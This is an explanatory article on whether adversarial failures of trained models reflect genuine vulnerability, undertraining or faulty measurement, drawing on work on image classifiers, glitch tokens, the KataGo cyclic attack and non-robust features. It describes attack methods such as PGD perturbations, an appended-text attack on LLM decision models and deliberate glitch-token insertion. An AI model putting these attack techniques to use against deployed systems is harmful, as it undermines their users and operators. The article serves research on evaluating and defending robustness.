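# Adversarial Vulnerability or Undertraining? Controls and Diagnostics for Robustness Claims

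## What a reported failure of a trained model can mean

Adversarial vulnerability is a weakness that makes a model's failures far easier to find by deliberate search than through ordinary use. Researchers usually infer it from an attack, in which they search for inputs that make a trained model fail and report how often they succeed. A high failure count can have other causes. The model may have had too little training, in which case it would do badly even without an attacker, or the test may have miscounted failures. Researchers need controls to tell these causes apart. Controls are comparison runs that differ from the reported test only in the suspected cause.

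### Training, testing and attacking a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training. The developer runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are with a quantity called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each adjustment is one training step, and a full pass through the examples is an epoch. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes this training stage from the deployment stage, when the finished model is used on new data. Attacks can happen at either stage. An attacker at the deployment stage controls only the model's inputs and does not change its parameters.

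Developers keep some examples out of training to see whether what the network learns applies to new inputs. They check the loss on one held-out portion, the validation set, during training and save another, the test set, for the end. Training loss tends to keep falling for as long as training lasts. Validation loss usually falls and then flattens, and it may rise again if the network overfits, meaning that it starts to fit quirks of the training examples. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the finished model gets right.

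Clean accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, and a poor guide to rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the arithmetic: if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it. An adversary does not try at random. An adversarial example, in their definition, is an input that someone has designed to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. With images, the usual version starts from a natural picture x and permits any altered picture x′ that stays within a small distance ε of it, for instance by changing no pixel by more than ε. An ordinary test averages the loss over natural inputs. The adversarial version finds the worst permitted alteration of each input and averages those losses instead:

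average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

Here f is the model, y the right answer, L the loss and D the measure of distance. Computing that maximum exactly is usually infeasible, so an attack searches for it. A successful search proves that a failure exists, but a failure may still exist if the search finds none.

What counts as permitted depends on the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want any error or a particular one, and may be able to read the model's parameters (a "white-box" attack) or only send inputs and see the answers ("black-box"). *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on decision models, which choose from a fixed menu of answers, such as whether a password-like string in public code is a real credential or a placeholder. The attacker wants one specific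 wrong answer, can only append text to one field of the record, sees only the chosen answer and the probabilities, and has at most 256 queries. Loosening any of these conditions would probably raise the success rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore treats attack success rates as meaningful only under a defined threat model and warns against comparing them directly across different ones.

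### Which failures to count

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge marked as successful. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for certain words, or another model. Even with a perfect judge, the rate depends on what goes into the denominator.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 test inputs right. Under attack, it still gets 440 of those 800 right, and the 200 it had wrong stay wrong. The model now fails on 560 of the 1,000 inputs, a raw failure rate of 56%. But 200 of those failures were there before the attack. The attack changed 360 of the 800 correct answers to wrong ones, or 45%.

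The 200 inputs that the model got wrong before the attack should be removed from both the numerator and the denominator, because an attack can't cause an error that was already there. Birur and colleagues therefore compute attack success rates only on records that the model answered correctly beforehand. Including the earlier errors is especially misleading when undertraining is a possible explanation, since a badly trained model makes more of them. If another model gets only 600 of the 1,000 inputs right, and 330 of those stay right under attack, its raw failure rate is 67%, which makes it look more vulnerable than the model at 56%. But the attack changed 270 of its 600 correct answers to wrong ones, which is 45%, the same rate as for the first model. The difference in raw failure rates comes entirely from the second model's lower accuracy before the attack.

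The rule's drawback is that it scores the two models on different inputs, and the 600 may be the easier ones. Birur and colleagues print the denominators in every table so that readers can see that the inputs differ. A stricter comparison would keep only the inputs that both models get right.

Carlini and colleagues note that many papers count an attack as successful only if the model answered the original input correctly, while some count any altered input that gets a different answer from the original. Under the looser convention, pushing a model from one wrong answer to another is a success. Accuracy under attack, here 44%, covers all 1,000 inputs. It suits someone deciding whether to deploy the model, who cares how many answers stay right and not why the others are wrong. But it doesn't separate the errors the attack caused from those the model already made. Carlini and colleagues ask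 for clean accuracy alongside any robustness result, and with both numbers (80% and 44%) a reader can calculate that the attack succeeded on 45% of the inputs the model originally got right.

### Undertraining in three senses

"Undertraining" sounds like one thing, and researchers use it for at least three: too few steps, too few examples, and missing kinds of example.

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, call a model fully trained when it has the lowest validation loss it can reach with its architecture, initial weights and training procedure. An undertrained model has a higher validation loss than a fully trained one and has trained for fewer steps. The condition on steps excludes overfit models, whose validation loss is higher because they trained for too long.

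An attacker who cannot see inside the target can train a stand-in, or surrogate, build adversarial examples against it, and hope that they fool the target too. Miller and Vosoughi found that partly trained surrogates worked better. Their classifiers of small images were fully trained after 80 to 89 epochs, but in a test where the surrogate and target shared an architecture, the best surrogates came from epochs 20 to 40. Attacks built on those surrogates worked at almost every stage of the target's training. This is modest evidence, from one architecture and one dataset, that extra training steps alone do not make a model much more resistant to attack.

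A network trained on a tiny dataset can easily meet this definition of "fully trained", because it can reach its own lowest validation loss even though that loss is still bad. Such a network is undertrained in the sense most familiar from language models, which is that it has seen too few examples. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of different sizes and concluded that the large models of the day were significantly undertrained, because developers had kept enlarging the models while holding the amount of text constant. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly one per parameter. Using the same amount of computation, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a large range of tasks.

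Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines models below this ratio as undertrained, meaning too large for their token budget. But it stresses that the ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget, so it isn't a threshold of competence. Current models are also far past it. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token) with between 1 and 10 billion parameters. Even if developers had trained on the same text four times, that would leave 260 distinct tokens per parameter. Without further evidence, a general shortage of text is therefore a weak explanation for such a model's failure.

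Even a very large training set can leave things out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that two bodies of text with the same number of tokens can differ in coverage, which is how well the training data represent the kind of input in the test. Tokens that a language model has rarely seen are a clear example. The model relies on a tokenizer, a separate program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers often build the tokenizer from different data than the model, so the vocabulary can contain tokens that the model almost never meets in training. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". When a prompt contains such a token, the model may produce nonsense.

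Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, built an automatic detector for these tokens. It looks for vocabulary entries whose internal representation resembles that of a token known to be absent from training, then tests these candidates with repetitive prompts that would make a model reproduce any normal token. It confirms a candidate if the model gives that token a probability below 1%. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-J, which took its tokenizer from the older GPT-2, had 200 confirmed tokens among 999 candidates, while GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had 10 among 993. Training longer on the same text would not help with a token that the text does not contain. Land and Bartolo observe that these tokens can cause problems whether they appear by accident or someone inserts them deliberately, so an attacker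 can also exploit a gap in the training data.

### Vulnerability, undertraining or a faulty test

One explanation for the 360 correct answers lost under the attack is that the model has an adversarial vulnerability, meaning that it handles ordinary inputs well but fails on some nearby inputs that hardly anyone would find without searching. NIST distinguishes attacks from design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. Under this explanation, the 360 failures count as the result of an attack.

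People disagree about what causes such weaknesses. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including the input's many dimensions, overfitting, and an influential idea that models rely on brittle features of the data, which predict the right answer but break under small changes. It also distinguishes "adversarial bugs", attacks that work without adding or removing any such feature. If the failure reflects a vulnerability, whatever its cause, training longer or on more ordinary data should raise clean accuracy but leave a fresh attack about as successful as before. The attack has to be fresh because retraining changes the parameters, so the old attack inputs may stop working even when new ones are just as easy to find. The failure should also persist in a better-built test, and random changes of the same size should seldom produce it.

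If undertraining is the cause, the failure should shrink once the model gets what it lacked. If it had too few training steps, more training on the same data lowers both the validation loss and the number of failures. If it had too few examples, more training on the same data only leads to overfitting, and the model needs new examples. If a kind of example was missing, even a large amount of new data may not help unless it includes that kind. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) offers related evidence from a comparison of vision models, in which scale without quality control brought minimal benefit to the robustness of CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, and careful data selection mattered more than volume. An experimenter who adds data and sees no change has therefore ruled out only a shortage of that kind of data. An undertraining failure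 should persist under a different judge, provided both judges are sound, and should appear without an attacker once the test includes enough inputs of the neglected kind.

The remaining possibility is that the model failed less often than the report claims. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask whether an attack success rate measures what it purports to measure. Their deliberately silly example is a test that scores a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus", which would give consistent results that have nothing to do with safety. Real faults are less obvious, such as a judge that misclassifies answers, or a comparison between the best of many tries for one attack and a single try for another. If the measurement is at fault, retraining has no dependable effect on the reported rate, while correcting the judge or the counting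 rule changes it without altering the model's parameters. This explanation often takes the least compute to check, since re-scoring stored outputs takes far less than training. Faulty tests can also hide real failures.

These explanations can all be true at once. Suppose a careful re-scoring shows that the judge was wrong about 60 of the 360, leaving 300. The developer then fills a gap in the training data, and a fresh attack on the same 800 inputs succeeds on 120 fewer. The remaining 180, or 22.5% of the 800, are the evidence for a vulnerability. Even that evidence is not conclusive, because the new training data may still have had gaps.

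Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on examples produced by an attack, should stop that attack whether the model merely lacked examples or has a deeper weakness. Success against the same attack therefore doesn't distinguish the two explanations. New attacks can help to do so. If the model merely lacked examples, its resistance should extend to close variants of the attack, whereas if the weakness is deeper, a new search should find other inputs that make the model fail.

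### KataGo and the cyclic attack

Researchers have pursued that disagreement furthest in the board game Go, where two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. David Wu's KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when the attack appeared, and far stronger than any human. It learns by playing against itself, and chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. The number of positions it examines before each move is called its visits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo, the victim. The adversary may make only legal moves, but can query the victim's network without limit.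 Its main strategy, the cyclic attack, is to build a small group that looks dead, let KataGo surround it with a large ring of stones, and then slowly surround the ring. In one game the team analysed, the adversary began surrounding the ring at move 74, and until move 189 KataGo could have saved it with moves that a human with a few months' practice might find. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses just one move before the capture. Most of the adversary's wins on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, are by more than 100 points. The adversary beats KataGo at superhuman settings in more than 97% of games, but loses to human amateurs.

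A finished game of Go has a score, so whether an attack succeeded is less open to dispute than with a chatbot, but the result can still depend on the scoring rules. The team's first attack won by getting KataGo to pass too early, and this counted as a win only because the rules in force gave KataGo no credit for territory that still had enemy stones in it.

The cyclic attack is consistent with either of the other two explanations. Wu suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to judge ring-shaped groups because these are normally very rare, which sounds like a missing kind of training example. KataGo's developers later added such positions to its training, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained program never lost to the original adversary but still lost to new variants of the ring. They suspect that self-play itself is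 the cause, because a program that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore and may settle on a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings.

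## The view that adversarial failures are ordinary errors in thinly covered regions

David Wu attributes KataGo's weakness to the fact that ring-shaped groups hardly ever came up in its training. His account is an instance of a wider view of adversarial failure. On this view, every trained model gets some inputs wrong, mostly inputs of a kind that its training covered thinly, and an attack is an efficient way to find the nearest of them. Adversarial vulnerability would then be ordinary error rather than a special flaw, and the usual remedy of better coverage would apply.

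Go positions have no natural scale of distance, so the precise version of the argument comes from image classifiers. A researcher can add a measured amount of random noise to an image, count the classifier's mistakes, and compare them with the mistakes an attack finds.

### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, base the argument on the error set E, the set of all inputs a model gets wrong. They assume that noise leaves the right answer unchanged, so a noisy picture of a panda should still be classified as a panda. Robustness to noise is the chance that a noisy image falls outside E. Adversarial robustness is the chance that a clean image lies further than ε from the nearest point of E. Both depend on E, since the noise error rate reflects how much of the space around an image E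 fills, and the attack distance reflects how close E comes to the image.

The inputs a model misclassifies can fill very little of the input space and still come close to a given image, for example by forming a thin spike that points at it. Some early explanations of adversarial examples supposed something similar, with isolated pockets of error scattered among correct answers. Ford and colleagues argue that in thousands of dimensions, a small set of errors can lie close to an image without any such unusual structure.

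A computer stores an image as a list of n numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, n is 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to every number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The squares of these n amounts average about σ², so a typical noisy copy lies about σ√n from the original. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.1, that distance is about 5.54.

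Now take a linear model, which has a single flat boundary between right and wrong answers. Its error set is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of the boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. The other 3,071 directions run parallel to it and make no difference. That one component is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. If the boundary is at distance d, the error rate μ is the chance that this component exceeds d, which is Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for d gives:

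d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23, about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. If each image had only three numbers, a typical noisy copy would be at distance 0.17, closer than the nearest error. The boundary is at the same distance in both cases, but in high dimensions nearly all of the noise's length is in directions that don't bring the image closer to the boundary, while an attacker can move the image directly toward it.

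The formula also shows that lowering the error rate adds little distance to the nearest error. If the model made one mistake in a million noisy copies instead of one in a hundred, that distance would grow from 0.23 to 0.48. An attacker who may change every colour value by up to 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, can move an image by up to 1.74, so a model that is almost perfect on noisy images could still have errors well within that attacker's reach.

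### How closely real networks match the prediction

Neural networks aren't linear, so the formula might not hold for them. Ford and colleagues tested it on several networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the loss while keeping it within a set distance. Most images fell close to the line for a linear model. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than the formula predicted.

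They also drew two-dimensional slices through individual images. For a CIFAR-10 image, the half-space model predicted the nearest error at a distance of 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the prediction was 0.246, and the attack found an error at 0.189. The predicted distance was therefore about half the distance the attack found in the first case and about 30% more in the second. In both slices, the boundary looked roughly straight, and the errors found by noise and by the attack lay in the same connected region.

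The published CIFAR-10 figures are inconsistent. The caption gives a noise error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04, for which the formula yields a distance of 0.115, but the published 0.081 corresponds to a rate of 2.1%. A misplaced decimal point seems likely, and the attack distance is within a factor of two of the prediction at either rate. The panda example is harder to explain. Its figures cover only mistakes for one class, miniature poodle, and an attack that could target any wrong class found an error at a distance of only 0.024. A half-space that close would contain about 38% of the noisy copies. Unless noise produced that mistake about that often, this error region is thinner than a half-space and the noise test understates the danger.

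For noisy images, the argument doesn't depend on flat boundaries at all. A familiar fact about fences is that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest perimeter. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is the counterpart for random noise: of all error sets that catch a given share of the noise, a half-space is the one that keeps the noisy images furthest away. Let μ, the share of noisy copies of an image that fall in E, be below one half, and let ε* be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. Then

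ε* ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), with equality when E is a half-space.

If any model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. An irregularly shaped error set can only make these distances shorter. Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found that the median distance to an error was close to this upper limit for all five networks.

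The theorem covers the noisy copies but not the clean image they came from, which could in principle be surrounded by correctly classified inputs. For clean images, the half-space formula is an empirical regularity. *From Approximation to Emergence* discusses a similar theorem for points on a high-dimensional sphere and concludes that such geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

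Recent measurements support part of the half-space picture. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close between those directions, which is evidence against isolated pockets of error. But the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks were curved, and near natural images they tended to bend away from the image. Random noise lands in an error region of that shape less often than in a half-space at the same distance, so for a given error rate under noise, the nearest errors would be somewhat closer than the formula predicts. Adversarial training flattened the boundaries, which is hard to reconcile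 with the earlier finding that the adversarially trained network departed most from the linear prediction, although the two results used different networks and different measures.

### Using the formula as a diagnostic

The formula gives a tester a simple procedure:

1. Take an image that the model classifies correctly and add noise, raising σ until the model gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong.
2. Multiply that σ by 2.33 to get the predicted distance to the nearest error.
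3. Run the attack, measure how far it had to move the image, and compare the two distances.

Adjusting σ for each image matters because, at one fixed, low noise level, many images will show no errors in a thousand tries, and the formula then gives no usable estimate. The error count can be rough. A thousand copies should give about ten errors, and if chance gives seven or thirteen instead, the multiplier changes only to 2.46 or 2.23.

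If the attack distance is close to the prediction, there is no need to suppose that the model has an unusual decision boundary. The noise test had already revealed the errors, and the attack found the nearest ones, though an attacker can still exploit them. If the attack distance is far shorter than predicted, the error regions are too thin for noise to hit, and the ordinary error rate doesn't explain them.

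If the measured attack distance is far longer than predicted, that is a reason to suspect the attack. Ford and colleagues tested a group of published ImageNet defences, such as compressing each image before classifying it. These defences had seemed to work because they deprived attacks of a usable gradient, the slope that a search like PGD follows. None of them improved accuracy in noise, which would have been an early warning that the errors were still as close to the images as before.

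The warning can be false. An adversarially trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, did resist small changes better, but its accuracy on noisy images fell from 96.9% to 78.2%. It had apparently learned to push each pixel towards pure black or white, which removes small changes and violates the assumption that the boundary is flat.

None of this explains why models misclassify noisy images in the first place. The obvious candidate is thin coverage, since ordinary training sets contain few noisy images, and small departures from training conditions can sharply reduce accuracy even without an attacker. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images, and it classified 57% of very noisy test images correctly. When those images were JPEG-compressed, a change people can hardly see, its accuracy was 10%. Adding noisy images to the training set doesn't fully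 solve the problem either. At σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. The network had overfitted, which suggests that it had too few examples.

### Why good clean accuracy can hide a shortage of data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, show that a dataset can be large enough for high clean accuracy but much too small for high robust accuracy (accuracy under attack).

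Their main example is an artificial task with two classes, centred on the points θ and −θ in d dimensions. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are about 1 in size. Each data point is its class centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of c·d^(1/4) per coordinate, where c is a small constant. When d is large, the noise in any single coordinate is much larger than the signal, so a classifier has to combine many coordinates to do well.

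One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner uses the example as its weights w, reversing the signs if it came from the −θ class, and classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x. For an input from the θ class, the signal contributes θ·θ = d to w·x. The noise terms have mixed signs and largely cancel, leaving a total of about c²d. This is smaller than d when c is small, so the sign is usually correct.

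An attacker who may shift every coordinate by ε can push each one against the sign of its weight, so that all d shifts add up instead of cancelling. Weights learned from a single example are mostly noise, each about c·d^(1/4) in size, so the attack changes the score by roughly ε·c·d^(5/4). This change grows faster with d than the signal does. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n. For the signal to exceed the attack's effect, n has to be on the order of ε²√d, or √d when ε is a fixed small number. *Kernels, Data & Physics*, lecture notes by Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), gives a short version of this derivation.

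So ordinary accuracy takes one example and robust accuracy takes on the order of √d. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm, whatever its computing power, has an expected error rate under attack of almost one half, about the same as a classifier that always gives the same answer. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so we can't use it to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 would need.

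This is the strongest case for the undertraining view, because the vulnerability here clearly comes from a shortage of data. Adding enough ordinary, unperturbed examples makes the same averaging rule robust, though it is fragile after only one.

Real datasets show a similar gap, although the experiments used adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a network learned to classify its training images correctly even under attack. On new images it got about 87% right without an attack and 47% with one. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

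A model can therefore pass every usual check for full training and still be undertrained for the task that the attacker sets. Miller and Vosoughi's criterion, the model's lowest achievable validation loss, uses clean inputs. A flat learning curve on clean inputs shows that more data of the same kind won't help much on those inputs, but more data might still help under attack. Ruling out undertraining requires a curve of accuracy under attack against training set size. An adversarially trained model can also show a sign of undertraining that takes less compute to measure, a large gap between its accuracy under attack on the training images and on new ones, like the gap of about 50 points on CIFAR-10.

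The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the model's design. In a second artificial task, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, Schmidt and colleagues show that one example is enough for robust accuracy as well, provided the model first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1. Linear classifiers without the rounding step again need far more. A similar step reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. An apparent shortage of data can therefore also be the result of a poor choice of architecture.

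### Whether the link to noise is only a correlation

For noisy images, the isoperimetric inequality shows that errors in noise logically imply errors nearby. This answers the objection that noise errors and adversarial errors merely occur together, perhaps because weak models have plenty of both. For clean images, the better evidence comes from changing the training. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise and adversarial training each increased both the amount of noise a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error, although training on noise increased the tolerance more and adversarial training increased the distance more.

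*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison covering 229 models and seven datasets, has since shown that the link is lopsided. The table gives its results for one network design on CIFAR-10. Mild noise changes each colour value by up to 0.03 and heavy noise by up to 0.12. The noise columns cover only images that the model classified correctly when clean. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks.

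| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct in mild noise | Correct in heavy noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | about 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Adversarial training also made the network more robust to noise, but training on noise made it no more robust to AutoAttack. This second result seems to count only partly against the view that adversarial failures are ordinary errors. Training on noise cut the error rate in mild noise from 2.4% to 0.9%. By the half-space formula, that moves the nearest error only about a fifth further away, too little to stop a strong attack, so a collapse under AutoAttack is expected. The calculation is rough because the error rates are averages over many images.

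The adversarially trained network is harder to reconcile with this view. Its error rate in mild noise, 0.4%, is not much lower than the other network's 0.9%, yet it withstood AutoAttack on nearly half of the images. The two networks differ much more in heavy noise, with error rates of 5% and 30%. So although frequent errors in noise are good evidence of errors close by, a low error rate in mild noise is poor evidence that there are none.

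*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports a similar split. As the experimenters narrowed an internal layer of an image model, its accuracy on images with noise, blur and weather effects fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, and its clean accuracy also fell. Its adversarial robustness was low throughout. The paper treats this as a sign that adversarial vulnerability has a separate cause, but the evidence is weakened because robustness was already low and had little room to fall. The result still shows that accuracy on corrupted images can change a lot with almost no change in adversarial robustness.

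### Whether "more data" means more than anyone can collect

The other objection is practical. If robustness takes vastly more data than exists, blaming a lack of data may be true and useless.

Researchers can generate more training data for small images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used image generators to produce 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, about 6,000 times the size of the original training set. Adversarial training on these images gave 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. Earlier progress had also been slow. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that accuracy had risen from 44% to 71% over the previous six years. They also found that extra computation improved results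 less in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a curve to many such training runs and extrapolated that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack had changed around a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. Some of the apparent shortfall therefore comes from the test itself, and more data would not remove it.

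*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' model first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the main public ranking. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in that ranking, none published after 2024. Researchers may have been unable to improve on the result, or they may have lost interest in such small images.

Training on more natural images does not help much either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* evaluates 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with an attack success rate about three percentage points lower. If that trend continued, the fitted line would reach zero at around 4 × 10¹⁷ images. The slope is uncertain because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and the attacks used changes such as masks, style changes and random perturbations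 rather than searching for the worst small change.

The difficulty of collecting enough data doesn't show that the explanation is wrong, because a model can still be short of data that nobody can feasibly collect. But it lets anyone defend the explanation against any result by saying that the model needs even more data. The view needs a prediction to be testable, and the natural one is that accuracy under attack keeps rising with more data after clean accuracy has leveled off. This happened on SVHN. Experimenters can also use synthetic data, which they can generate without limit. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used 66 million examples of synthetic curves.

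A developer who can't get enough data could need fewer examples by building the right assumptions into the model. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a learner that must handle almost any possible θ. The rounding step reduced the number of examples needed for black-and-white digits, but nobody has found a step that simple for colour photographs.

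## The view that adversarial vulnerability is separate and survives good training

A classifier can learn every useful pattern in its training images and still be easy to attack if some of those patterns are fragile. This possibility is much of the case for treating adversarial vulnerability as separate from ordinary error. If this view is right, more data of the same kind won't help, because the fragile patterns will predict the right answer in the new data too.

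### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this argument its best-known form. They call any function that turns an input into a number a feature. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every input:

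average over (x, y) of [ the minimum of y·f(x + δ) over all permitted δ ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

Suppose the colour values in photographs of cats were on average 0.01 higher than normal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and those in photographs of dogs 0.01 lower, while individual values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Nobody would notice the difference. But if a classifier added up all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the sum would average 30.7 above normal for cats and 30.7 below for dogs, with a standard deviation of about 11, and the classifier would be right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by 8/255, or about 0.03, can shift the sum by 96 and reverse nearly every answer.

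In the artificial task that Schmidt and colleagues studied, enough examples made the classifier robust because the signal in each coordinate was larger than the change the attacker was allowed to make. Here the allowed change is three times the signal, so a classifier that relies on this pattern stays vulnerable however many examples it learns from. To become robust, it would have to ignore the pattern, and ordinary training does nothing to make it do so.

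### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such patterns by building a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class and used PGD to change the image slightly so that the network put it in that class. They added the altered image to a new training set with the target class as its label, so a picture that is plainly a cat might be labelled "deer". They then trained a fresh network on the new set alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

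They chose the targets at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog" under the rule. They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad animal groups. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
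| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because guessing would give 10%. Restricted ImageNet is unbalanced, with dogs making up 118 of its 203 original categories.

The fixed rule provides the stronger evidence. A network that had learned only what people can see would call a cat a deer and get almost every test image wrong. With random targets, the changes might contain faint traces of the target class's visible features, and Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. They explain the fixed-rule result poorly, because the visible content of every image in that experiment points to a wrong answer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated both CIFAR-10 experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

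These accuracies are evidence against the idea that attacks exploit chance patterns in a small training set, because such patterns would not help a model classify new photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until it produced the same internal response in an adversarially trained network as the original. A new network, trained on the altered images in the ordinary way, classified 85.4% of clean test images correctly and 48.2% under a weak attack, compared with 4.5% under that attack for a network trained on the original images. When they altered the images using an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one, accuracy under attack was 0.8%, so the procedure alone doesn't produce the robustness.

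But the gain was limited. Under an attack twice as strong, accuracy fell to 21.9%, compared with 70.9% for adversarial training. In the replication by *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, a network trained on such images classified only 2.0% of images correctly when the attacker could change colour values by up to 8/255, and most of the successful attacks again used fragile features. Filtering the data through a robust network evidently left some fragile patterns for the next network to learn.

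### Attacks that exploit one network's mistakes

If separately trained networks learn the same fragile patterns, an attack built for one should often work on another. Ilyas and colleagues found support for this when they compared five network designs. The designs that learned best from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by attacks built for the original network.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that attacks without this property also exist. Nakkiran searched for image changes that pushed one network towards the wrong class while pushing ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, towards the right one. These changes fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule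 experiment with these changes. The network trained in that experiment learned only the visible shapes. It got 2.5% of ordinary test images right, and on 75.9% it gave the class that the rule would assign.

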